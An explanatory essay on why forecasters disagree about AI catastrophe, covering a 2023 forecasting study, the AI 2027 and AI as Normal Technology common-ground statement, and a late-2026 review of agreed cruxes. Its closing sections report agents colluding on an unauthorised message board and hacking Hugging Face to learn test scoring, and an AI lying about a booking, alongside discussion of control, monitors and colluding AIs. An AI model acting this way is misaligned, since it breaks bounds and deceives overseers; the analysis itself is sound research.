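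The institute based this account of the two worldviews on its reading of forum posts, calls and surveys, and did not measure the worldviews the way it measured forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such differences are much harder to study with data. He hoped to test them by asking both groups whether the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If the concerned group thought it did and the skeptics thought it didn't, this would suggest a more general disagreement about how fragile the world is.

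### The same argument on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) found something similar using a different method. In *Why They Disagree*, they analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. A version revised in September 2026 covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and sort these into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then used the models to compare every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, looking for the premises where each pair first differed.

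They found disagreement in 7,526 pairs of arguments. On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements in a pair were about causes and 25.7% were about forecasts, though both made up a much smaller share of the arguments' premises. Present facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Another 11.1% of the disagreements were about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both considered extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

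Koçak and colleagues say the main division is between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design and can therefore control, while pessimists see a process whose makers cannot foresee its results. This matches the 2023 participants' dispute about goals quite closely. Koçak and colleagues also note that their method shows outsiders much of what the 2023 study found about where the two sides agree and differ, without months of work by the opponents themselves.

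However, none of the map's five types of premise covers how much to trust a kind of argument, which Rosenberg and colleagues thought was a large part of the problem. The models therefore had to classify such disagreements as something else. One of the root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy was whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies is evidence about a risk that allows no second chance. The models classified this as a dispute about facts, but it is the same argument about base rates that the skeptics and the concerned group had.

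Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they were judging how well the models had extracted the arguments, which is easier than explaining a disagreement. The guests also mostly weren't answering each other. Still, both studies make it unlikely that the dispute over extinction is mainly about values. Koçak and colleagues conclude that evidence can gradually settle disputes over forecasts and causes. That is less encouraging here because the forecast is for 2100 and the 2023 participants expected little from the evidence due by 2030.

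### Should they have agreed by the end?

A theorem the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to suggest that reasonable people in their position should have agreed. It shows that two perfectly rational people must assign the same probability to a claim if they started with the same prior and their current estimates are common knowledge. A prior is the set of probabilities they held before seeing any evidence, and common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

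To prove this, let *M* be the set of possibilities that fit everything the two people commonly know. Anne's own information divides *M* into smaller parts, and her estimate must be the same number, *a*, in every part because it is common knowledge. Her probability of the event given *M* is an average over those parts, so it is also *a*. By the same reasoning, Ben's probability given *M* equals his estimate, *b*. Since they began with the same prior, they assign the event the same probability given *M*, so *a* and *b* are equal.

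An example shows how people could reach agreement by repeating their estimates. Someone draws a number from 1 to 9, and Anne and Ben estimate the probability that it is either 3 or 4. Both know that Anne is told whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and that Ben is told whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Anne is told 1–3, so she says one-third. Ben is told 1–4, so he says one-half. From his answer, Anne can infer that the number is between 1 and 4. If it were 4, she would now be certain of it, so when she says one-third again, Ben rules out 4 and changes his estimate to one-third.

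Ben learns something when Anne hears his estimate and doesn't change hers. By this logic, every concerned participant who stayed at 25% after weeks of listening to the skeptics gave the other group evidence, as did every skeptic who stayed at 0.1%. Neither group treated the other's unchanged estimates as evidence, and the theorem's assumptions help explain why.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any member can act alone, notes that the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful in practice. Rosenberg and colleagues think it failed here: the two groups started with different priors and got little new evidence from talking. Different priors can keep people apart even when they agree completely about what the evidence means. In terms of odds, the rule for learning from evidence is:

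new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The final medians were 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned participants, or odds of about 0.0012 and 0.25 to 1. Suppose both groups saw evidence they agreed was ten times as likely in a world where AI was going to cause a catastrophe as in one where it wasn't. The skeptics' median would rise to 1.2% and the concerned group's to 71%. The gap between them would grow from 20 percentage points to 70, even though both groups had learned the same thing.

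The theorem also assumes that each person knows the other is rational. The participants saw each other's forecasts, but the two groups did not trust each other's reasoning enough to learn much from them. Aumann's ideal reasoners differ only in what they have observed, while the skeptics and the concerned group mostly disagreed about what follows from an observation.

Different priors do not fully excuse the disagreement. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a person who keeps an unusual prior must believe they came by it in a better way than others came by theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may all have shaped the participants' views. Training might be a good reason to trust one's own prior, but it is hard to see how personality or social incentives could be.

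Philosophers have a related dispute about disagreement between "peers", people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends with the same record at this kind of sum each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become much less sure of their answer, and neither should insist that the other slipped. Adam Elga's "equal weight" view generalises this: before looking at who said what, I should think my peer is as likely to be right as I am, and the disagreement itself gives me no reason to change that.

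Thomas Kelly has defended the opposite view. He argues that someone who has judged the evidence correctly is not in the same position as someone who hasn't, and should not have to give up a good conclusion because of the other person's mistake. Scholars often behave this way. Those who kept their beliefs after an adversarial collaboration told Isch and colleagues that the evidence for their original hypothesis was strong. The difficulty with Kelly's view is that the person who made the mistake usually feels just as sure of being right.

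Elga thought the equal weight view demands less in messy disputes than it seems to. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so each has reason to think the other is unreliable on the whole subject and therefore not a peer. The 2023 groups were in much the same position, because a skeptic who distrusts long theoretical arguments will not think someone who relies on them is equally good at judging AI risk.

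But people can easily abuse this escape, because it lets them dismiss opponents for their views. Evidence from outside the dispute is a better guide to who is a peer. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on questions that had already resolved, and their accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried they were about the long run. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, so this proves little about 2100, but it gives each side some reason to take the other's estimate seriously. The skeptic who deferred to the higher forecasts around them still ended at only 0.02%.

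Participants who wanted to give each other equal weight would also have had to choose how to average their estimates. The midpoint between the final medians is about 10%, while the institute's method of combining probabilities, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.7%. Even the lower figure is fourteen times the median skeptic's estimate.

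## What did the authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree on?

The 2023 participants studied each other's arguments for two months and still disagreed about the risk by a factor of more than a hundred. In November 2025, some of the best-known people on each side tried the more modest task of listing what they agree on. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points accepted by Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the five people behind "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen). The five agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that several policies are worth supporting, and on much of what they expected before 2029. But they did not estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and much of their agreement applies only until AI surpasses people.

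### The argument beforehand

The two teams already knew each other's views well. Kokotajlo had debated both Kapoor and Narayanan, and Lifland had debated Kapoor. In summer 2025, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind "AI 2027", had also published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's long response to "AI as Normal Technology". Alexander and his colleagues disputed six claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, that "speculative" risks deserve less attention, and that it is too early to prepare for distant risks.

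Part of the dispute was about how much AI is used now, and people who disagree about that are unlikely to agree about how much it will be used in 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan had drawn their evidence from cautious institutions. They had looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Alexander replied that the boldest users would determine how quickly AI was adopted, and cited a study that found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In the September guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two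 surveys probably measured different things.

They also disagreed about which risks deserve attention. Kapoor and Narayanan call a risk speculative if further research might show that it was zero all along. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war. Alexander and his colleagues saw no such difference, because someone who knew the whole future would put each risk at 0% or 100%, and everyone else has to guess. They compared the argument to early March 2020, when some people thought the new coronavirus was too speculative a threat to worry about, but admitted that a critic could answer with the panic over Halley's Comet. The 2023 groups had much the same disagreement about base rates, and the choice of example matters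 just as much here.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought that Alexander had mostly failed to address their argument. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing pushed them to forecast as well as possible, and that better methods had since repeatedly broken the human record. But Kapoor and Narayanan count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they took the improving record as support for their view, because people with better tools can keep up.

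The two teams even disagreed about what a forecast should contain. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the "AI 2027" team often asked them what the world would look like in 2027. When they answered that it would look much like 2025, the team pressed them about 2035 or 2045. Kapoor and Narayanan consider detailed scenarios that far ahead meaningful only to people who already share the "AI 2027" view. The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get them to commit to a date for transformative AI.

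Even so, Alexander and his colleagues called the other team "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". They noted that both teams already favoured transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. The teams therefore agreed on much of the policy in the joint statement before they wrote it.

### A search for disagreements

The joint statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Larsen and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none, although they still disagreed wildly about the long run.

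*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed workshop on using AI to automate AI research, attended by people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Larsen co-wrote the report, while Kapoor and Carlini took part only in the discussion. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected AI to automate most of the research quickly and then far surpass people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still worse than people in some important areas. *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with CSET's Helen Toner, describes the participants as having tried and failed to agree on what effects to expect from automated research.

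Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Toner and colleagues use, helps explain how people can expect much the same next few years and such different futures. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work in AI research and does it *s* times as fast as people did. If the remaining work takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

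Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only twice as fast once AI did half the work, and about 3.3 times as fast once it did 70%. At 99%, it would go 100 times as fast. Both groups can therefore expect AI to do a growing share of the research for some time without a dramatic acceleration, though they disagree about the last few tasks.

Toner and colleagues describe four ways the automation of AI research could proceed. AI might soon take over the remaining tasks, so that each improvement speeds up the next. It might take them over but make too little progress for the acceleration to continue. AI might remain unable to do some tasks, such as devising whole new research programmes. Or people might keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

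They also warn that new evidence may not settle who is right, because each group can explain why a result that counts against its view is only temporary. For example, AI models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that someone would soon fix. If AI instead takes over a growing share of research tasks, the second group will expect it to take over the rest. The first can reply that AI is doing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that its progress will soon stall. Kahneman and Treisman needed a few minutes to explain away an unwelcome result, but these groups already have their explanations. Neither explanation is unreasonable, and one of them may be true.

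The best evidence may also come late. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting the direction of a whole research effort at the top. They knew of no benchmarks (standard tests) for the top two rungs, and AI may show little progress there until shortly before it can automate everything. They suggest watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs.

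The participants broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration was possible and that people should start preparing for it. They also wanted better information about how AI companies use AI in their own research, but disagreed on whether companies should have to provide it and how much of it the public should see.

Carlini wrote the first draft of the joint statement, based on conversations at the CSET workshop and elsewhere. The others then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. This was a common-ground exercise rather than an adversarial collaboration, since nobody tested anything. This kind of rewriting also favours sentences that everyone can accept, so the exact wording matters.

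### Before and after strong AGI

Point 1 is that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. Point 2 is that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it in the near future. Kapoor and colleagues define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate with others at least as well as the best humans. It could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

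Much of this follows from the definition of strong AGI. Until it exists, people are still better at some tasks, so workers who lose one task to AI can probably move to another, and partly automated research is still limited by how fast people can do the rest. Once strong AGI exists, it is better at those other tasks too, so workers have none left to move to. People can accept all this whether they expect strong AGI in two years or never.

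Some parts of point 1 don't follow from the definition of strong AGI. The five expect that, until strong AGI, AI will speed up research but not dramatically, will spread gradually through the economy, and will not be able to work on its own for long periods. This forecast could turn out to be wrong, since an AI could work alone for weeks and still be worse than people at many jobs. AI could also surpass people at most jobs and change the world enormously without meeting the definition. The "AI 2027" team say in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the last few jobs take a long time to automate.

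Kapoor and Narayanan qualify point 2 more heavily. They accept that their view will have failed, or will no longer be useful, if strong AGI arrives within the next decade. But they think strong AGI might also arrive more slowly, and that their view could still be helpful then. Neither side says anything clearer in the statement about what would count against its own view than this concession about the next decade.

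Kapoor and Narayanan also regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together, so a model that had passed every laboratory test would presumably not yet count. In their September guide, they doubted that people would necessarily know whether someone had built AGI, even afterwards. The two sides could therefore disagree in 2035 about whether Kapoor and Narayanan's condition for failure had been met.

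### Forecasts that leave room for surprises

In point 3, the five expect most existing benchmarks to "saturate" within a few years, meaning that AI will match or beat human experts on every task in them. They call it only "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. These benchmarks include SWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks.

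They disagree about what such scores would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think the benchmarks are poor measures of real work, so a superhuman score on SWE-Bench would not show that AI could replace software engineers. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The "AI 2027" team agree that scores exaggerate how useful a model is, but they think the exaggeration is smaller. They treat RE-Bench and the similar HCAST tasks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own research. Kapoor and Narayanan's view resembles that of the 2023 skeptics, who expected to learn nothing about the risk from seeing AI solve a famous problem in mathematics.

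In point 4, the five say that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't send a customer to London by accident. AI might do well on average but still occasionally fail spectacularly, for instance by getting lost on the website and then lying that it had booked the ticket. The "AI 2027" team think someone will fix these flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to take much longer.

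All five also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The "AI 2027" team agreed "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. When they published "AI 2027", their medians were two to four years earlier.

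The word "probably" can hide a large disagreement. Someone whose median date for strong AGI is 2030 might see a 40% chance of it arriving before 2029, and someone else might see a 1% chance, but both could agree that it probably won't arrive before then. Both groups in the 2023 study could likewise have agreed that AI would probably not cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, despite the wide gap between their estimates.

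A forecast that something is possible, or would not be very surprising, is even less informative because it is consistent with either outcome. The predictions about new science and the world of early 2029 are more useful because events could prove them wrong.

Point 5 is that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. This is only a lower limit, and the five say they disagree about the upper one. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could eventually automate most mental work, as machines have taken over most physical work, but at the pace of earlier technologies. They expect people to have plenty left to do, including controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. The "AI 2027" team expect AI as important as the internet to lead very quickly to AI that matters more than any other technology in history.

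### Nobody has solved alignment

The statement's strongest warning, in point 6, is that nobody has solved the alignment of current AI systems and that, on the current path, AI will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. The five therefore agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They want more alignment research, but also ways of controlling AI that would work even if it is misaligned.

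Kapoor and Narayanan signed this even though they had called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed. The statement defines alignment broadly, as training AI to behave in line with "our values and expectations". By that definition, a chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned, and so is an AI that tries to seize power. Kapoor and Narayanan can therefore accept that today's systems are misaligned in many ordinary ways without expecting one to turn against its developers.

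The two sides disagree about what will happen as AI improves. Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment is helpful but that other methods of control will also help manage AI's effects. The "AI 2027" team agree about weaker systems but expect those other methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

Point 6 still commits Kapoor and Narayanan to keeping power away from even those AI systems that have passed their evaluations, and the "AI 2027" team to safeguards that don't depend on solving alignment first.

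### Policies for the time before AI surpasses people

The last five points are about policy:

| Point | What both sides accept | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions | Whether to hand over important decisions to a future AI that has proved trustworthy |
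| 8 | Leading developers should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers need protection | What should happen if an auditor finds a model dangerous |
| 9 | Governments need technical experts who can follow AI's progress and help evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake | How far governments should restrict what companies build |
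| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Whether to restrict access to the most powerful models |
| 11 | Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether to allow rapid improvement in the open |

The five raise the first of these open questions in a footnote. The "AI 2027" team think it may make sense to give AI important responsibilities one day, after rigorous proof that it is aligned or under adequate control, but nobody is close to such proof. So the side more frightened of AI says it might eventually hand over power, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to keep making the decisions. Not everyone accepts point 7 even for current AI. By the time the statement came out, Albania already had an AI "minister", at least formally, and Sam Altman had talked about OpenAI having the first AI chief executive.

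The joint statement does not address the other questions in the right-hand column, which include the two sides' main policy dispute. In their original essay, Kapoor and Narayanan urged governments to reject "nonproliferation", the attempt to stop powerful AI from spreading, because they thought it would concentrate the technology in a few hands and leave society less resilient. Alexander and his colleagues replied that in practice nonproliferation mostly means rules for large companies and treaties between countries, and that these might even help open-source developers compete. The statement also does not address slowing AI development.

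The agreement is therefore about measures that are useful on either view and require neither side to give up much. Alexander and his colleagues were happy to cooperate on these, but thought that harder choices would eventually come and that people should make them knowing that AI could be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their guide that even the relatively easy policies will be very hard to put into practice, and that if people can't manage those, there is little hope for more radical ones. For example, the five agree in point 8 that developers should be required to disclose their safety measures, but the participants in the CSET workshop could not agree on how much disclosure should be compulsory.

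In point 10, the "AI 2027" team welcome the spread of AI even though they fear superintelligence. They expect the most important users to be AI companies, governments and the military. They think the greatest danger begins when AI companies use AI to build better AI, so a hospital or law firm that adopts a chatbot adds little to that danger. Wider use also helps people learn what AI can and can't do, and lets defenders use it against cyberattacks.

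Point 11 comes closest to the central disagreement. The "AI 2027" team expect AI that automates its own research to improve explosively, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect other obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold it back. Kapoor and Narayanan had said that self-improving AI was not a crux for them, but the joint statement quotes them admitting that their whole view might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself. In the terms of the 2023 study, seeing AI improve itself would have some value of information for them, though they put no number on it. It would also help if governments were already watching for it.

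### Can a laboratory build strong AGI?

Kapoor and Narayanan think that no company will produce strong AGI just by training larger models in a laboratory, because an AI will have to learn from the world, which will limit how quickly it can improve. They compare AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved by practising, but they took more than two decades because each round of practice took place on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous.

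Alexander and his colleagues answered that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. They suggested that self-driving cars took longer because AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and they saw no reason why it always would. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles doubted that this was the whole explanation, because learners make the right movements almost at once, including some counterintuitive ones that nobody has taught them. Learners may therefore be reusing abilities they already have. If evolution provided those abilities, AI would have to get them some other way.

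Even an AI that could learn from very little data would sometimes have to wait for the results of real experiments. Drug trials take time no matter how capable the researcher is, and societies limit experiments on people for good reasons. Toner and colleagues therefore distinguish between how much data an AI needs to learn a new task and how far it can get without a series of real experiments, each building on the last. If AI does well on both, automated research could quickly produce systems that transform the world outside AI companies. If not, the effects of automating AI companies would take longer to reach the rest of the world, which would give governments time to respond.

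Toner and colleagues suggest measuring some of this by checking whether AI needs less data for new tasks as it automates more of its own research, how well training in simulations carries over to the real world, and whether machines can collect experimental data by themselves.

The results still might not settle the dispute, because Kapoor and Narayanan call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They think that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, and that they *should*. Alexander and his colleagues expect a superintelligent AI to overcome some of those limits itself, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. If governments gave up the limits, Kapoor and Narayanan could say that people had ignored their advice, even though their forecast would have been wrong.

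### Can people control AI without aligning it?

Kapoor and Narayanan's case for control comes mostly from ordinary computer security. To stop phishing, email providers filter suspicious mail, browsers block dangerous sites, and companies train their staff, rather than trying to prevent people from writing deceptive messages. Similarly, auditors could examine an AI before its release, monitors could watch what it does, and people could limit what it has access to. Kapoor and Narayanan also see a drawback in relying on a model to judge whether a request is harmful. To do that well, it would need a lot of information about the user, which someone could steal.

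Alexander and his colleagues accepted that such methods work against ordinary threats, but thought a superintelligent AI would be more like a hostile intelligence service. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still worries that its own employees might be spies. They also doubted that people could rely on one AI to defend them from another, because if both were misaligned, they might make a deal with each other.

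Alexander's side concedes that if AI stays as limited as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, control might work indefinitely, so much of the disagreement about control depends on how capable AI becomes. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the two questions as more separate. They say a person could consistently accept their account of AI's slow economic effects without sharing their confidence in control. Someone persuaded by their evidence on hospitals and law firms would still need other reasons to think that auditing and monitoring can contain a very capable system.

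### How people responded

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, endorsed all eleven points. One reader of Asterisk, the magazine that published the statement, welcomed the statement because people would now find it harder to claim that disagreement among experts was a reason to abandon all caution.

The argument over the original essay continued. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Alexander, who had not signed the joint statement, was more generous. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he left some room for dates after 2045, partly because smart people like Kapoor and Narayanan thought them possible.

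Another reader at Asterisk asked the "AI 2027" team whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60–70% of the work in AI research by 2027 but people still had to supply the creative ideas. By Amdahl's law, research could then go at most about 2.5 to 3.3 times as fast. Under point 1, the answer seems to be yes, although the team's footnote might let them say no.

The same reader asked Kapoor and Narayanan whether they really thought AI was extremely unlikely to learn to make complicated travel bookings from ten examples instead of 10,000. The reader also asked what specific evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The five had not said, but they had promised to keep working together on measures that would show which future was coming.

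## Have the agreed tests and predictions been met so far?

AI has already met one of the 2030 cruxes from the 2023 study by solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But neither group's median participant had expected this to make them much more worried. Most of the cruxes that would have alarmed people more remain unmet, and a few are hard to judge. One prediction in the joint statement has clearly failed. Its five authors thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 it was doing so in mathematics and computer science.

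### The 2030 cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues published the full wording of the questions they asked in 2023. The table compares the main questions with events up to 5 December 2026. The percentages are each group's medians from 2023, with the concerned group's first.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem from a list of the most famous in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Met |
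| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Not met |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system that has sought power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | Unclear |
| A leading model shows that it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | 15% / 5% | 18% / 0.22% | Unclear |
| AI writes and releases better AI software without being asked | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | Not met |
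| The computing power needed for a top benchmark result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.30% | Not met |
| US regulation requires testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | Not met |
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 0.12% | Unclear |
| AI causes two disasters, the second about ten times as bad as the first | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | Not met |

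For the mathematics question, AI had to solve one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, or the Collatz conjecture. Researchers at Open Philanthropy would judge whether the key pieces of the solution came from prompts to an AI system. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is on both lists.

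The skeptics' median estimate of the risk would be 0.12% if this breakthrough happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median would be 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't, even though seven of the eight concerned participants who answered would become more worried if it happened. In a group this small, one person who would become less worried can pull the median down.

The change would be noticeable for some of them. A participant might put the risk at 25%, give the breakthrough a 10% chance and expect to raise their estimate to about 33% if it happened. The value of information for that participant would be about the same as the concerned group's median for this question. Six of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates, and the other three would become more worried.

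The question they all answered covered any date before 2030. The proof came about three years before that deadline and within weeks of several other major results, so a participant could reasonably react to the speed as well as to the proof.

A yes to the evaluators' question, the best convergent crux, requires METR or a similar project to conclude that AI can acquire resources, copy itself and survive attempts to shut it down. The most relevant event so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.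 The incident shows that agents can coordinate and get into other people's computers, which bears on acquiring resources, but it doesn't establish that they can copy themselves and survive attempts to shut them down.

Some concerned participants had found avoiding shutdown the hardest part to imagine. Zoe expected copies running on rented cloud computers to leave logs that people could trace. Two skeptics, Gus and Kim, said that a positive finding would raise their estimates from 0.5% and 0.02%, respectively, to 5%. Kim added that this depended on whether the result was real or only "passing a toy model threshold". The July break-in was real, but it demonstrated something other than avoiding shutdown.

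The question about a developer disabling its own system is harder to judge. The system must have cost at least $10 million to develop and must have shown one of seven kinds of power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking on its own initiative. The break-in appears to satisfy that part of the question. The developer must then try to disable or destroy the system, by choice or because a regulator insists. Stopping a test run or adding safeguards might not count.

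The US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). But it used export controls, it acted before the July break-in, and the models were available again on 1 July. If a panel decided that something in 2026 qualified, nine of the eleven skeptics would become more worried, though their median would reach only 0.20%.

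It is also uncertain whether AI models have shown sustained deception. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so these cases are poor examples of deception. The message board used by OpenAI's agents is a better candidate, but breaking a rule does not necessarily mean deceiving the experts who set it.

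An AI that writes better AI software would meet the crux only if nobody had asked it to write the software and it released the result without permission. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, mention that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller one, saving researchers several weeks. The model's developers wanted that work done. AI could take over most AI research in this way without ever meeting the crux. All eight concerned participants who answered, and nine of the ten skeptics, would have become more worried if the crux were met.

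The efficiency question has a similar weakness, because progress could be extraordinarily fast and still count as a "no". In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict text they have not seen. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. But the crux requires the computing power needed for a benchmark result to fall 100-fold within a month. Even if efficiency improved a thousandfold in a year, the average monthly gain would be less than twofold.

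The two groups' forecasts on compulsory testing were 70 percentage points apart, with the concerned group at 80%. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to the Lawfare analysis, this is a licensing system in practice, but the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI were before Congress in early December, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and none had become law. The concerned group's forecast could still prove the better one, but the answer would not change either group's median estimate of risk.

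The answer to the coding question depends on whether AI can write code "reliably" and "bug-free", because length is no longer much of an obstacle. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes two large experiments from early that year. In one, AI agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and it could compile the core of the Linux operating system. In the other, hundreds of agents produced a web browser with more than a million lines of code. Users reported technical defects in both. Newer models may do better, but a large program that works is not enough to show that AI can reliably write bug-free code.

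### The joint statement's forecasts

Most of the joint statement's forecasts have end dates between 2027 and 2029. The five authors expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years, and possibly every benchmark in three technical reports by 2027 or 2028. They wrote in Asterisk that this could include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and even the third version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test meant to measure general intelligence.

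The broader forecast is on track, as models have largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues list five prominent benchmarks that needed successors within two years, and quote Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". It is still unclear whether one system will beat experts on every benchmark in the three reports.

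A benchmark can also lose its value before AI gets full marks. In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct answers, as Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Even a perfect programmer would score below 100% on a test that rejects correct answers, so an AI score that stays below 100% may not mean people are still better.

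The two sides agreed that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is at real work, but disagreed about how much. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) offers some evidence. Epoch's staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard the staff expect of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

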